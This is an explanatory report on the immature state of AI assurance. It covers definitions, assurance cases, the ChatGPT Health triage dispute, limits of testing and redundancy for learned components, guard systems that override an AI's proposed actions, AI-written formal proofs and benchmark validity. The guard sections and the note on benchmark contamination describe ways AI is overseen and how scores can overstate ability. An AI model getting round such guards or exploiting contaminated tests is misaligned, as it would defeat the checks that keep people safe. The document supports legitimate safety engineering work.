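# The early state of AI assurance science and engineering, and the case for public and private investment in it

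## What is AI assurance, and what does it mean to call it nascent?

AI assurance is the work of finding, assessing and managing the risks of a system that contains artificial intelligence, so that others can use evidence to decide whether to rely on it. A hospital might need that evidence before buying diagnostic software, or a regulator before licensing a drone. Few such organisations can inspect the system themselves, and the developer, who can, usually has an interest in selling it. Older industries dealt with the same problem through audits, certificates and test laboratories. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where independent accountants check a company's figures for people who have to rely on those figures.

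AI assurance normally applies to an AI-enabled system, meaning all the software, hardware, staff and procedures that work together, including at least one AI model. Beyond that, definitions differ. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs six federally funded research centres, defines assurance as a process of "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout such a system's life, so that it "operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders". Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) explain this definition in the MITRE paper *AI Assurance*. The risks they consider include physical danger, problems with privacy, security and equity, and minor failures that hurt nobody but make a tool less useful.

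The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as work that "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems". Measuring means gathering data on how a system works. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating means putting the findings into a report, a dashboard or, eventually, a certificate. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, uses almost the same words in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* and calls the goal "justified trust". That phrase relies on a distinction between trust and trustworthiness that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government advisory body, drew in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is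 a property of the thing being trusted. People run unnoticed risks when they trust an untrustworthy system, and lose the benefits of a trustworthy one when they distrust it.

A team could satisfy the British definition by accurately reporting that a system is dangerous, but MITRE's would also require it to manage the risk. In a third usage, assurance is the result of the work. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US defence department and MITRE, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within its defined scope. Scope matters throughout this literature. Robbins and colleagues think it "not particularly useful, or even feasible" to assure AI apart from a particular use.

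### From a claim to a decision

Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI triage tool that reads a nurse's intake notes and recommends how soon a doctor should see the patient. Assurance begins with a claim specific enough to be proven false: of the adults who walk into this emergency department needing immediate care, version 2 of the tool, with a nurse confirming each recommendation, will send fewer than one in a hundred to the waiting room.

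The next step is to gather evidence. The hospital might run the tool on last year's records, then run it for a month without showing nurses its recommendations and log how often their decisions differ from it. Connecting this evidence to the claim takes an argument, which assumes that next year's patients will resemble last year's, that doctors labelled the old cases correctly, and that nurses will still read the recommendations critically late in a night shift. If any of these assumptions is false, the claim can be unsupported even when the test results are excellent. Finally, somebody decides whether to deploy the tool, restrict it (for example, by excluding children or patients with chest pain), or reject it.

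Engineers write such reasoning down as an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of these documents, describes a hierarchy in which concrete evidence supports low-level claims, which in turn support the top claim. The aerospace, rail, automotive and healthcare industries use assurance cases. For robots and other physically embodied AI, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the model version, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk, and that the case list the changes that would require reassessment. The same paper cautions against adding up pieces of evidence that share a hidden weakness. In the triage example, if the same doctors labelled both the old records and the cases from the silent month, a labelling mistake they repeated would corrupt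 both results.

A dispute from 2026 shows how much can depend on the argument. In January, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people on their symptoms. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. They had written 60 clinical scenarios and varied each in 16 ways, for 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct answers using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement by Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the team works. In one asthma case, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

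*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputed drawing conclusions about patients from those answers. The test had required the tool to pick a letter, whereas a person at home types a worry and reads a paragraph. The paper tested six frontier models on the 60 scenarios in four formats, keeping the medical information constant. Scores changed with the format, but not in the expected direction. Rewriting the scenario as a patient's free-text message made results slightly worse, while combining the patient's wording with a forced choice of category did better. These results do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, but the 52% figure describes its performance in only one format, and anyone who applies it to people at home has to justify doing so.

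### Testing, alignment and regulation

Performance testing measures how well a system does a task. CDEI lists it as one technique on a spectrum that runs from impact assessment, which depends heavily on judgement, to formal verification, which mathematically proves that software meets a specification. A MITRE pilot shows what a performance test alone would have missed. The team built a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient and reads vital signs with a camera. The camera's accuracy is an obvious thing to test, but the team worried most that the robot would get lost, or that it would mistake one patient for another and so put even an accurate reading in the wrong medical record. They redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures at once, added an independent check on the robot's position, and ended with a list of 58 risks.

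Alignment researchers try to change AI models so that they pursue what their developers intend. Assurance provides evidence about whether those changes worked and whether the system around the model is acceptable. The fields overlap, since tests that alignment researchers devise can serve as evidence in an assurance case. But assurance must also cover failures outside the model, because even a well-aligned model would have filed the wrong patient's blood pressure if the robot had stopped at the wrong bed.

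Regulation sets requirements and attaches legal consequences to them. In CDEI's account, assurance is how people find out whether organisations meet those requirements, and it also covers questions that no rule settles in advance, such as whether a particular automated decision was fair. Even then, assurance needs an external criterion. The UK government wrote in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that technical standards for AI systems, and for assuring them, were still developing. By the government's own criterion, much of what firms now sell as AI assurance may therefore be advice.

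The word "audit" causes further confusion. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits from assurance, following accounting. They say an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment and to find fault, while assurance also examines the process that produced the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this work auditing.

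### Who does the assessing

The standard vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product meets its requirements. In *Conformity Assessment Basics*, the US standards agency NIST defines a first party as the supplier, a second party as the purchaser or user, and a third party as an independent body with no interest in transactions between the other two. Testing of the triage tool is first-party assessment if the vendor does it, second-party if the hospital does it before signing the contract, and third-party if an independent laboratory does it. NIST lists government separately because of its special role where the requirements are legal ones.

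Kim and colleagues define third-party assessors more loosely, requiring only that they come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A consultancy that hopes the vendor will hire it again meets this definition, but it has a weaker claim to having no interest in the sale. CDEI considers first- and second-party assurance insufficient in many cases, because the business interests of the people involved give outsiders reason to doubt what they report. A vendor's own tests still have value, since the vendor has the best access to the system and can fix the problems it finds.

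### Where the diagnosis comes from

MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) calls the science and engineering of AI assurance "nascent", in a sentence that others have since echoed and that also appears in the Robbins paper of the same main title. The MITRE document is a short brief on the AI Assurance Summit that MITRE held on 6 June 2024 for US officials who operate or certify AI-enabled systems. More than 150 people from more than 20 agencies attended, and 13 government experts spoke under the Chatham House rule, which bars attributing remarks to speakers. "Nascent" is MITRE's own judgement, from the brief's background section, and not a finding of the experts. It is consistent with the basic questions they raised about how to decide what to test and how to document the conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

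MITRE named two gaps in particular. First, assurance tools and methods exist, but people cannot yet apply them quickly and effectively to a specific use. A hospital with a triage tool, for example, cannot find a ready-made test procedure that suits it. Second, there is no accepted way to judge how consequential an AI system is and match the amount of assurance to it. Most people would agree that a triage tool needs more evidence behind it than an appointment reminder, but there is no standard for how much more. Robbins and colleagues compare the situation to cybersecurity two decades earlier and conclude that progress will take significant investment from government and industry.

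MITRE has a stake in the view that AI assurance is nascent. It had announced its own assurance laboratory in March 2024, and the summit's panelists envisioned a national network of such laboratories in which federally funded centres, the kind MITRE runs, would have a critical role. But other organisations have reached the same view. CDEI called the British market for AI assurance fragmented and nascent in 2021. *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), calls the whole set of frameworks, standards and accreditation rules nascent, but adds that some methods already work for narrow applications, while those for large language models "remain in their infancy". MITRE's own *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, by Ward, Stanley and colleagues, counted more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on the subject but found no standardised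 approach.

These sources do not all mean the same thing by "nascent". The British documents are mostly about a market, which can grow while its methods stay poor. The UK government's 2025 roadmap put the country's assurance sector at 524 companies and about £1 billion of economic output, but still called it nascent and described the quality of its goods and services as "currently unclear". Revenue and the number of published frameworks are therefore weak signs of maturity.

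### Five tests of a mature field

Accountancy offers a partial model of mature assurance. CDEI lists what an accounting engagement requires: three separate parties, a subject that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a stated conclusion. These requirements cover a single engagement. In a mature field, results must also be comparable across engagements and prove reliable afterwards, which suggests the five tests below.

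Triage is a fair place to try them out, because a recent review covers the evidence. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for prospective studies with real patients, published between 2015 and November 2025. From 2,209 database records and a citation search, it found four that qualified, all of tools that follow hand-written rules. No study of a machine-learning or generative system qualified, but the review excluded retrospective and simulated tests, so weaker evidence may exist.

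1. Agreed quantities to measure. Specialists should mean the same thing by the same number. In the four studies under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the study with the lowest figure counted only missed urgencies that could have caused harm. Another reported 97.6% "safe" triage for a tool that matched the nurse's exact category 53.7% of the time.

2. Known uncertainty. A result should come with an honest range. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three studies, 1,303 patients in all, and estimated under-triage at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 92%. When they rescored the studies at a common threshold the interval shrank to between 0.8% and 32.6%, so mismatched definitions had caused part of the trouble. Small samples cause more. One tool caught all ten emergencies it met, and a tool that misses one emergency in five would do the same about 11% of the time.

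3. Repeatable methods. A second team that follows the same procedure should get the same answer, and both should know which details of the procedure affect it. The argument over ChatGPT Health was about exactly such a detail, the format of the answer, and it began after the headline figure had become public.

4. Qualified independent assessors. Buyers need a way to tell a competent assessor from a confident one. The Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* puts the requirements as impartiality, competence and professionalism. In 2025 the UK government found that no body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of the existing certifications in AI assurance. A British consortium to build a profession was still taking shape in June 2026, as the trade association techUK described in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

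5. A record of predictions checked against outcomes. If an assessor predicts that fewer than one urgent patient in a hundred will end up in the waiting room, someone should count a year later, and assessors as a group should have a known rate of being right. None of the four triage studies assessed adverse events, so the fact that none reported a serious one carries little weight. Building such a record depends on monitoring systems after deployment, and that is the assurance service customers request least, according to the Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*.

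## Why do established safety methods not carry over to machine learning?

Commercial aviation has a record of checked predictions, which AI triage lacks. In 2022 the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years without one. The figure appears in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US committee that studied machine learning in cars, medical robots, power grids and other physical systems whose failure can injure people. Nearly all current AI uses machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The committee did not cover chatbots, and it described the field as of the end of 2024.

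Engineers made aircraft this safe through a process they refined over decades. The committee concluded that this process does not work as it stands when a component is a learned model.

### The classical process, step by step

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), by the critical-software specialists Bloomfield and Rushby, outlines how engineers develop flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and medical devices. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, write requirements that eliminate or reduce each one, turn the requirements into a specification of what every part must do, and build the parts. Then they verify that the system matches the requirements and specification, and monitor it in service. At each step they check their work against a document from an earlier step.

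Established safety methods start with hazard analysis. In one common method, HAZOP, engineers go through a design and ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extending the method to AI with prompts such as "is a lie" or "is biased". This can work when the system has a specific job, but a general-purpose language model has none, so its hazards include those of every use people find for it. Systems with a narrow job can still encounter situations outdoors that no analyst listed. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a self-driving Cruise taxi that then dragged them along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set had included such a case. The National Academies committee wants public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each, but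 few exist.

The most serious obstacle is the lack of a written specification. For a conventional brake controller, a specification states how much pressure to apply, and how quickly, for each wheel speed and pedal position. Nobody can write the equivalent for a camera system that has to detect pedestrians, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Instead, developers collect photographs, have people mark the pedestrians, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs mostly match the marks. As the National Academies committee puts it, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples."

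Examples make a poor specification. If none of the training photographs shows a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the examples don't specify how the model should respond to one. Examples can also impose requirements that nobody intended. If most of the pedestrians in the photographs are on crossings, the model may learn to detect pedestrians by looking for painted stripes, and it would still score well on test photographs from the same collection. Labelling mistakes become mistakes in the specification, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system do the labelling.

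It is also hard to tell what a data set covers. Any two photographs differ in many pixels, so "close to the training data" has no obvious meaning. Many projects also use data gathered for another purpose. The committee would like engineers to write specifications for the data, stating how much a component needs and in what ways the data must vary. Its report lists tools for writing these specifications as the first of ten research gaps.

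With ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Some code may serve no requirement, as when a program includes a whole mathematics library to get one function, and engineers must then show that the extra code does no harm. They can't do this with a neural network. No particular weight makes a self-driving car stop for children, and nobody can separate out the weights that serve no purpose and check that they are harmless. Researchers have begun to associate clusters of artificial neurons with concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged this work to be some way from the understanding that assurance needs. The committee lists two research gaps: practical methods for detecting when a model has learned a coincidence instead of a cause, and methods of explaining predictions that take less manual work.

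Verification normally combines tests with reasoning about the cases in between. For example, a bridge that holds 40 tonnes and 60 tonnes will hold 50. Software lacked this continuity long before machine learning. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explained that programs fail on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, rather than under excessive load that a designer could allow for with a margin. Neural networks are an extreme case. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, recognised a photograph of a school bus but labelled it an ostrich after a change too small for a person to notice. The committee asks for verification methods that work on larger networks, metrics tied to particular scenarios, and ways to evaluate a whole application throughout its life. It found little in the academic literature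 or in standards about evaluating learned components after engineers have integrated them into a system.

Once aircraft are in service, aviation safety relies on prompt reporting of every incident and on regulators who can order repairs or ground a fleet, as the US regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A system with a learned component should also detect when it has left its operational domain, the range of conditions that its training covered. Current methods have difficulty telling whether a new input resembles the training data, and their success depends on that data having varied in the right ways, which nobody can check before deployment. Learned components are also harder to repair, because the usual remedy is to add examples and retrain, which may change answers to inputs unrelated to the incident, whereas a programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can work out what else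 depends on it.

The remaining gaps the committee identifies are in learning methods that cope with changing conditions and in general ways to express and calibrate a model's uncertainty. Conformal prediction works for simple labels, returning a set of labels that has, for example, a guaranteed 99% chance of including the right one. But for more complex outputs, such as the outline of a tumour or the path a cyclist will take, researchers seem to devise a new way of representing uncertainty each time.

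The report summarizes this in five findings. Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures (S-1). Machine learning matches or beats people at many tasks, but in physical systems it brings risks such as misclassification and vulnerability to attack (S-2). Learned components do not meet safety-critical standards, because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee that they will perform consistently in all conditions (S-3). Using them safely requires a new engineering discipline with its own research agenda (S-4), as well as new standards, regulations and testing methods (S-5).

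S-3 calls for components with verified accuracy throughout their operational domain, yet the National Academies committee concedes in its explanation that such components "will never be perfect" and that system designers must plan for this. Perfecting the component and designing around its errors are different research programmes, and the arithmetic of rare failures favours the latter.

### Errors per image and failures per hour

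The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee correctly labels 97.0% of pictures in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, while safety-critical systems are commonly expected to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap on their own. Both figures are rough. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper, and the report's first chapter describes the gap as 95% against 99.99999999%, which would be one error in ten billion.

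A larger difficulty is that the classifier's score counts errors per image, while the aviation requirement, the best-known source of the 10⁻⁹ figure, counts failures per hour. Regulators say a catastrophic failure should not be expected during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights averaging 90 minutes, which implies a maximum failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

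To compare the numbers, we need to know how many inputs the system handles. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the system processes K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, or roughly Kpt when that product is small. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this formula to a system that reads ten inputs a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The permitted failure probability per input is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At ten inputs a second, a classifier that is wrong 3% of the time would make about 1,080 mistakes an hour, so the gap is much wider than it appears from the percentages.

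A mistake about an image is usually not a failure of the whole system. Confusing a spaniel with a terrier counts as an error on ImageNet, but a car should brake for either. A car's cameras also capture the same object in many successive frames, so the car can recover from one wrong label. A system can also fail even though its sensors have detected the object. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. An error rate per image would not have predicted this crash. Converting that rate into a failure rate per hour requires a model of everything the system does with the labels.

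### Redundancy

Engineers often build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Suppose a car has six obstacle detectors, each of which misses an obstacle 3% of the time, and the car brakes if any of them detects one. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six miss the same obstacle is 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion.

If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that blinds all six, such as glare from a low sun, that cause alone makes them fail together in 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 of trials, or 0.3%. This is about four million times the earlier figure, and adding a seventh detector does not help if glare blinds that one too. For the joint rate to fall below one in a billion, shared causes would have to account for fewer than one miss in 30 million. The car would also brake unnecessarily in about one trial in six if each detector independently gave a false alarm in 3% of trials.

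Software failures often share a cause. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when programmers don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to learned components, and two models trained on the same photographs will also tend to fail on the same kinds of input.

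A developer also cannot establish by testing that versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran them for a century would probably see no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would estimate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times too low. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that diversity brings some increase in reliability over a single version, but a developer cannot multiply the error rates together and present the product as a measurement.

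### How much testing is enough

A tester could skip the reasoning about parts and run the whole system for long enough to bound its failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p.

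Testing is practical for modest claims. To show that its triage tool misses fewer than one emergency in a hundred, a hospital needs about 300 emergencies with no misses, or about 470 if the tool misses one. But showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

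Two papers from 1993 made this limit well known. Butler and Finelli used the stricter requirement of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight and calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with ten thousand copies. Littlewood and Strigini derived that someone who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours, which means even odds of lasting as long again. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not remove the limit, because the frequent faults show up first and the rest become harder to find. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

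Testing can be enough for systems that make few decisions and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for their requirement. Many AI models can answer test questions much faster than users would ask them. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, and for medical advice that can take several physicians.

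Airlines fly with software that has to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement, but its certification rests on evidence about how engineers designed and built it, not on 342,000 years of testing. The aviation industry's software guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, states that methods for estimating the probability of software errors do not give results that can be trusted enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

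Bloomfield and Rushby explain why evidence about a system's design matters so much. If engineers have examined a design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, and the system then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for another 10n. Without that prior confidence, they could give it only a 50% chance of running for another n. Manufacturers can therefore start with a small fleet and use each year of safe operation to support the claim for the next. But most of the confidence predates the test, because anyone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults already gives it at least a 95% chance of never failing from one. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that a good development process could justify so strong a belief. By their formula, a method that has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses has an expected success rate of 11 in 12, or about 92%, on the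 next.

The classical argument already had a weak point before machine learning arrived, though its defenders can reply that commercial aircraft have been very safe. Engineers have no such record for a learned component, and they lack the understanding of its design that initial confidence depends on. This leaves them mostly with the 3/p rule.

Even that rule holds only while future use resembles the test. Testers have to draw their trials at random from the conditions of actual use and judge every outcome correctly. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to convert results from one environment to another. A hospital that moves its triage tool from adults to children has to start counting failure-free hours again. It also has to restart the count after a change to the software, because a repair can introduce a worse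 fault than the one it removes. When a developer replaces a model with a retrained version, the old model's hours count towards the new one only if someone can argue that the two behave alike in relevant respects.

Driverless cars are an example of what field data can support under these limits. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal accident before its operator could claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A large commercial fleet could conceivably cover that distance, but showing that the cars are a hundred times safer would take 30 billion miles. The public may well want the larger margin. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic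 deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so testing claims about them takes fewer miles of driving. If human drivers have a certain kind of injury crash once every million miles, they would have about 50 over 50 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had 20 over the same distance on comparable roads, the improvement would be too large to attribute to chance. The comparison would hold for the roads and weather in which the cars drove, and for software versions similar to those that drove most of the miles. It would not justify a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but a city could still use it to decide whether to admit the cars.

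### Guards around the learned part

If nobody can show that the learned part of a system is reliable enough, engineers can try to design the system so that its safety does not depend on that part. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach, which they call the "dependability" perspective. Supporters of the "trustworthiness" perspective instead try to assure the AI component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby see a range of positions between the two.

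Their main device is a guard, usually conventional software that checks each action the AI proposes and overrides any that would break a safety rule. The guard has to check only the situation that has arisen, which is much easier than proving in advance that the AI will behave well in every situation. For example, if an AI-piloted drone must stay within a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can track its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Engineers know how to assure both systems, so the safety argument does not depend on the AI's quality. For the triage tool, a guard could be a rule that sends every patient with chest pain straight to a doctor, whatever the model recommends. Designers can sometimes change the task to make a simple guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

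Nuclear power stations layer several such protections, an arrangement known as defence in depth. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift towards the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they go beyond it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The other two keep disruptive and expensive shutdowns rare. British guidelines at the time of Littlewood and Strigini's paper did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, and any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

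The approach can fail when the guard depends on perception. A guard that stops a car from hitting people needs data on where the people are, and machine learning is the best available way to get it. If the guard uses the same perception system as the car's main software, both will miss the same pedestrians. As Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model."

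One alternative is a simple guard without machine learning, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake, but it covers only some of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government classification with 37 categories of accident, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A crude guard also intervenes too often. For example, it slams on the brakes for a cardboard box that the car's main software has identified as something it can drive over.

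A guard with learned perception would intervene earlier and more smoothly, and passengers might accept it, but engineers would then have to assure the guard's perception, which nobody can do. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between this kind of guard and one that they could assure but passengers might not accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both. The main AI drives. A second system, with its own sensors or differently trained perception, looks only for unidentified obstacles and keeps a wide margin around them. A conventional backup brakes in an emergency. The second system would have changed lanes well before the box, and the backup would not have had to act. Engineers need to show only that the second system makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, a modest claim that testing might support. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several backups for different conditions,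 with radar and braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. An additional component would choose among them, and it would need a high standard of assurance.

This design reduces how much anyone has to trust machine learning, but the safety argument still depends on how many of the real hazards the backup can detect and handle. Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim to have settled that question for an open street, and their research agenda includes assurance for AI-based perception. Even defining a guard for a chatbot is difficult, because a guard needs a definite rule to enforce and much of what makes an answer harmful is hard to write down as a rule.

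### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification avoids the need for large numbers of tests because a proof covers every case at once. Engineers write a precise statement, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory, and prove it. A computer can then check the proof. Until recently, this was too expensive for almost everyone (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that AI can now do this work on a large scale. They used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

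The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team converted existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The proofs are about 180 million lines long. While constructing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

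In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they did not yet do so for any problem. They saw two weaknesses. The first is that proofs can contain mistakes, which is much less of a concern when a computer checks every line. The second is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself, and this limit remains. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 specific entry points and assume a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment. They establish that a program exits normally, not that its output is correct. For the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, Claude also proved that the implementation conforms to its published standard, which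 is closer to what Littlewood and Strigini had in mind.

Guards could benefit soon. A guard without machine learning is conventional software with written rules, so cheaper proofs should make it cheaper to assure.

Proofs about ordinary code do not extend to the behaviour of a large model. A language model runs on ordinary code, and a proof could show that this code performs the model's calculations correctly and never crashes, but the model's triage advice could still be wrong. To prove that the advice is right, someone would first have to define formally which patients are urgent, based on whatever they type. Developers use a learned model because nobody can write that definition. The fuzzing tests had a usable specification, "does not crash". Even with AI that writes proofs faster, someone would still have to specify what counts as good medical advice.

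Researchers have found some precise properties to prove about neural networks. The most common is robustness, meaning that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the label the network gives it. Even robustness is hard to prove for large networks, because the more precise methods split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. At the end of 2024, the leading tools worked on small image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and were orders of magnitude short of handling the perception models in use. The National Academies committee did not consider it feasible to scale existing methods up to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on.

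Robustness to tiny changes also matters less for a self-driving car than robustness to conditions such as snow and low sun, which alter an image in ways that no simple limit on pixel changes describes. Some researchers train a generative model to imitate such conditions, then try to prove that the classifier gives the right label for everything the generator can produce. Such a proof would apply to real conditions only to the extent that the generator imitates them accurately.

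## Do AI evaluations measure what they are said to measure?

Nobody can prove that a large language model gives good advice, and no practical amount of testing can show that its failures are rare enough for the most critical uses. People therefore judge these models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to judge how well it reasons or how safe it is. The scores support those judgments only to the extent that the benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the property in question. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to test for traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly.

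Benchmark designers start with a phenomenon they want to measure. They choose a task that should depend on it and a metric that turns the answers into a number, which they or their readers then use to make a claim about the phenomenon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Such a problem might ask how much change a customer gets from $20 after buying three notebooks and a pen.

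GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but its designers acknowledged that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as logic. A model that gets a problem wrong may have misread the question or reasoned badly, and the overall score doesn't distinguish the two. Bean and colleagues suggest rating each problem for how much of each skill it demands.

GSM8K also involves arithmetic, which its designers did not set out to test. They gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the benchmark, so a team that leaves it out is running a different test. A bigger problem is contamination, where a model has seen test questions or their answers during training. When researchers wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that scores can also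 fall after controlled changes to the existing problems.

GSM8K is scored by exact match, so an answer is correct if its final number is right. This scoring is objective and takes little effort, but it also marks an answer correct when the model has memorized it or made two mistakes that cancel out.

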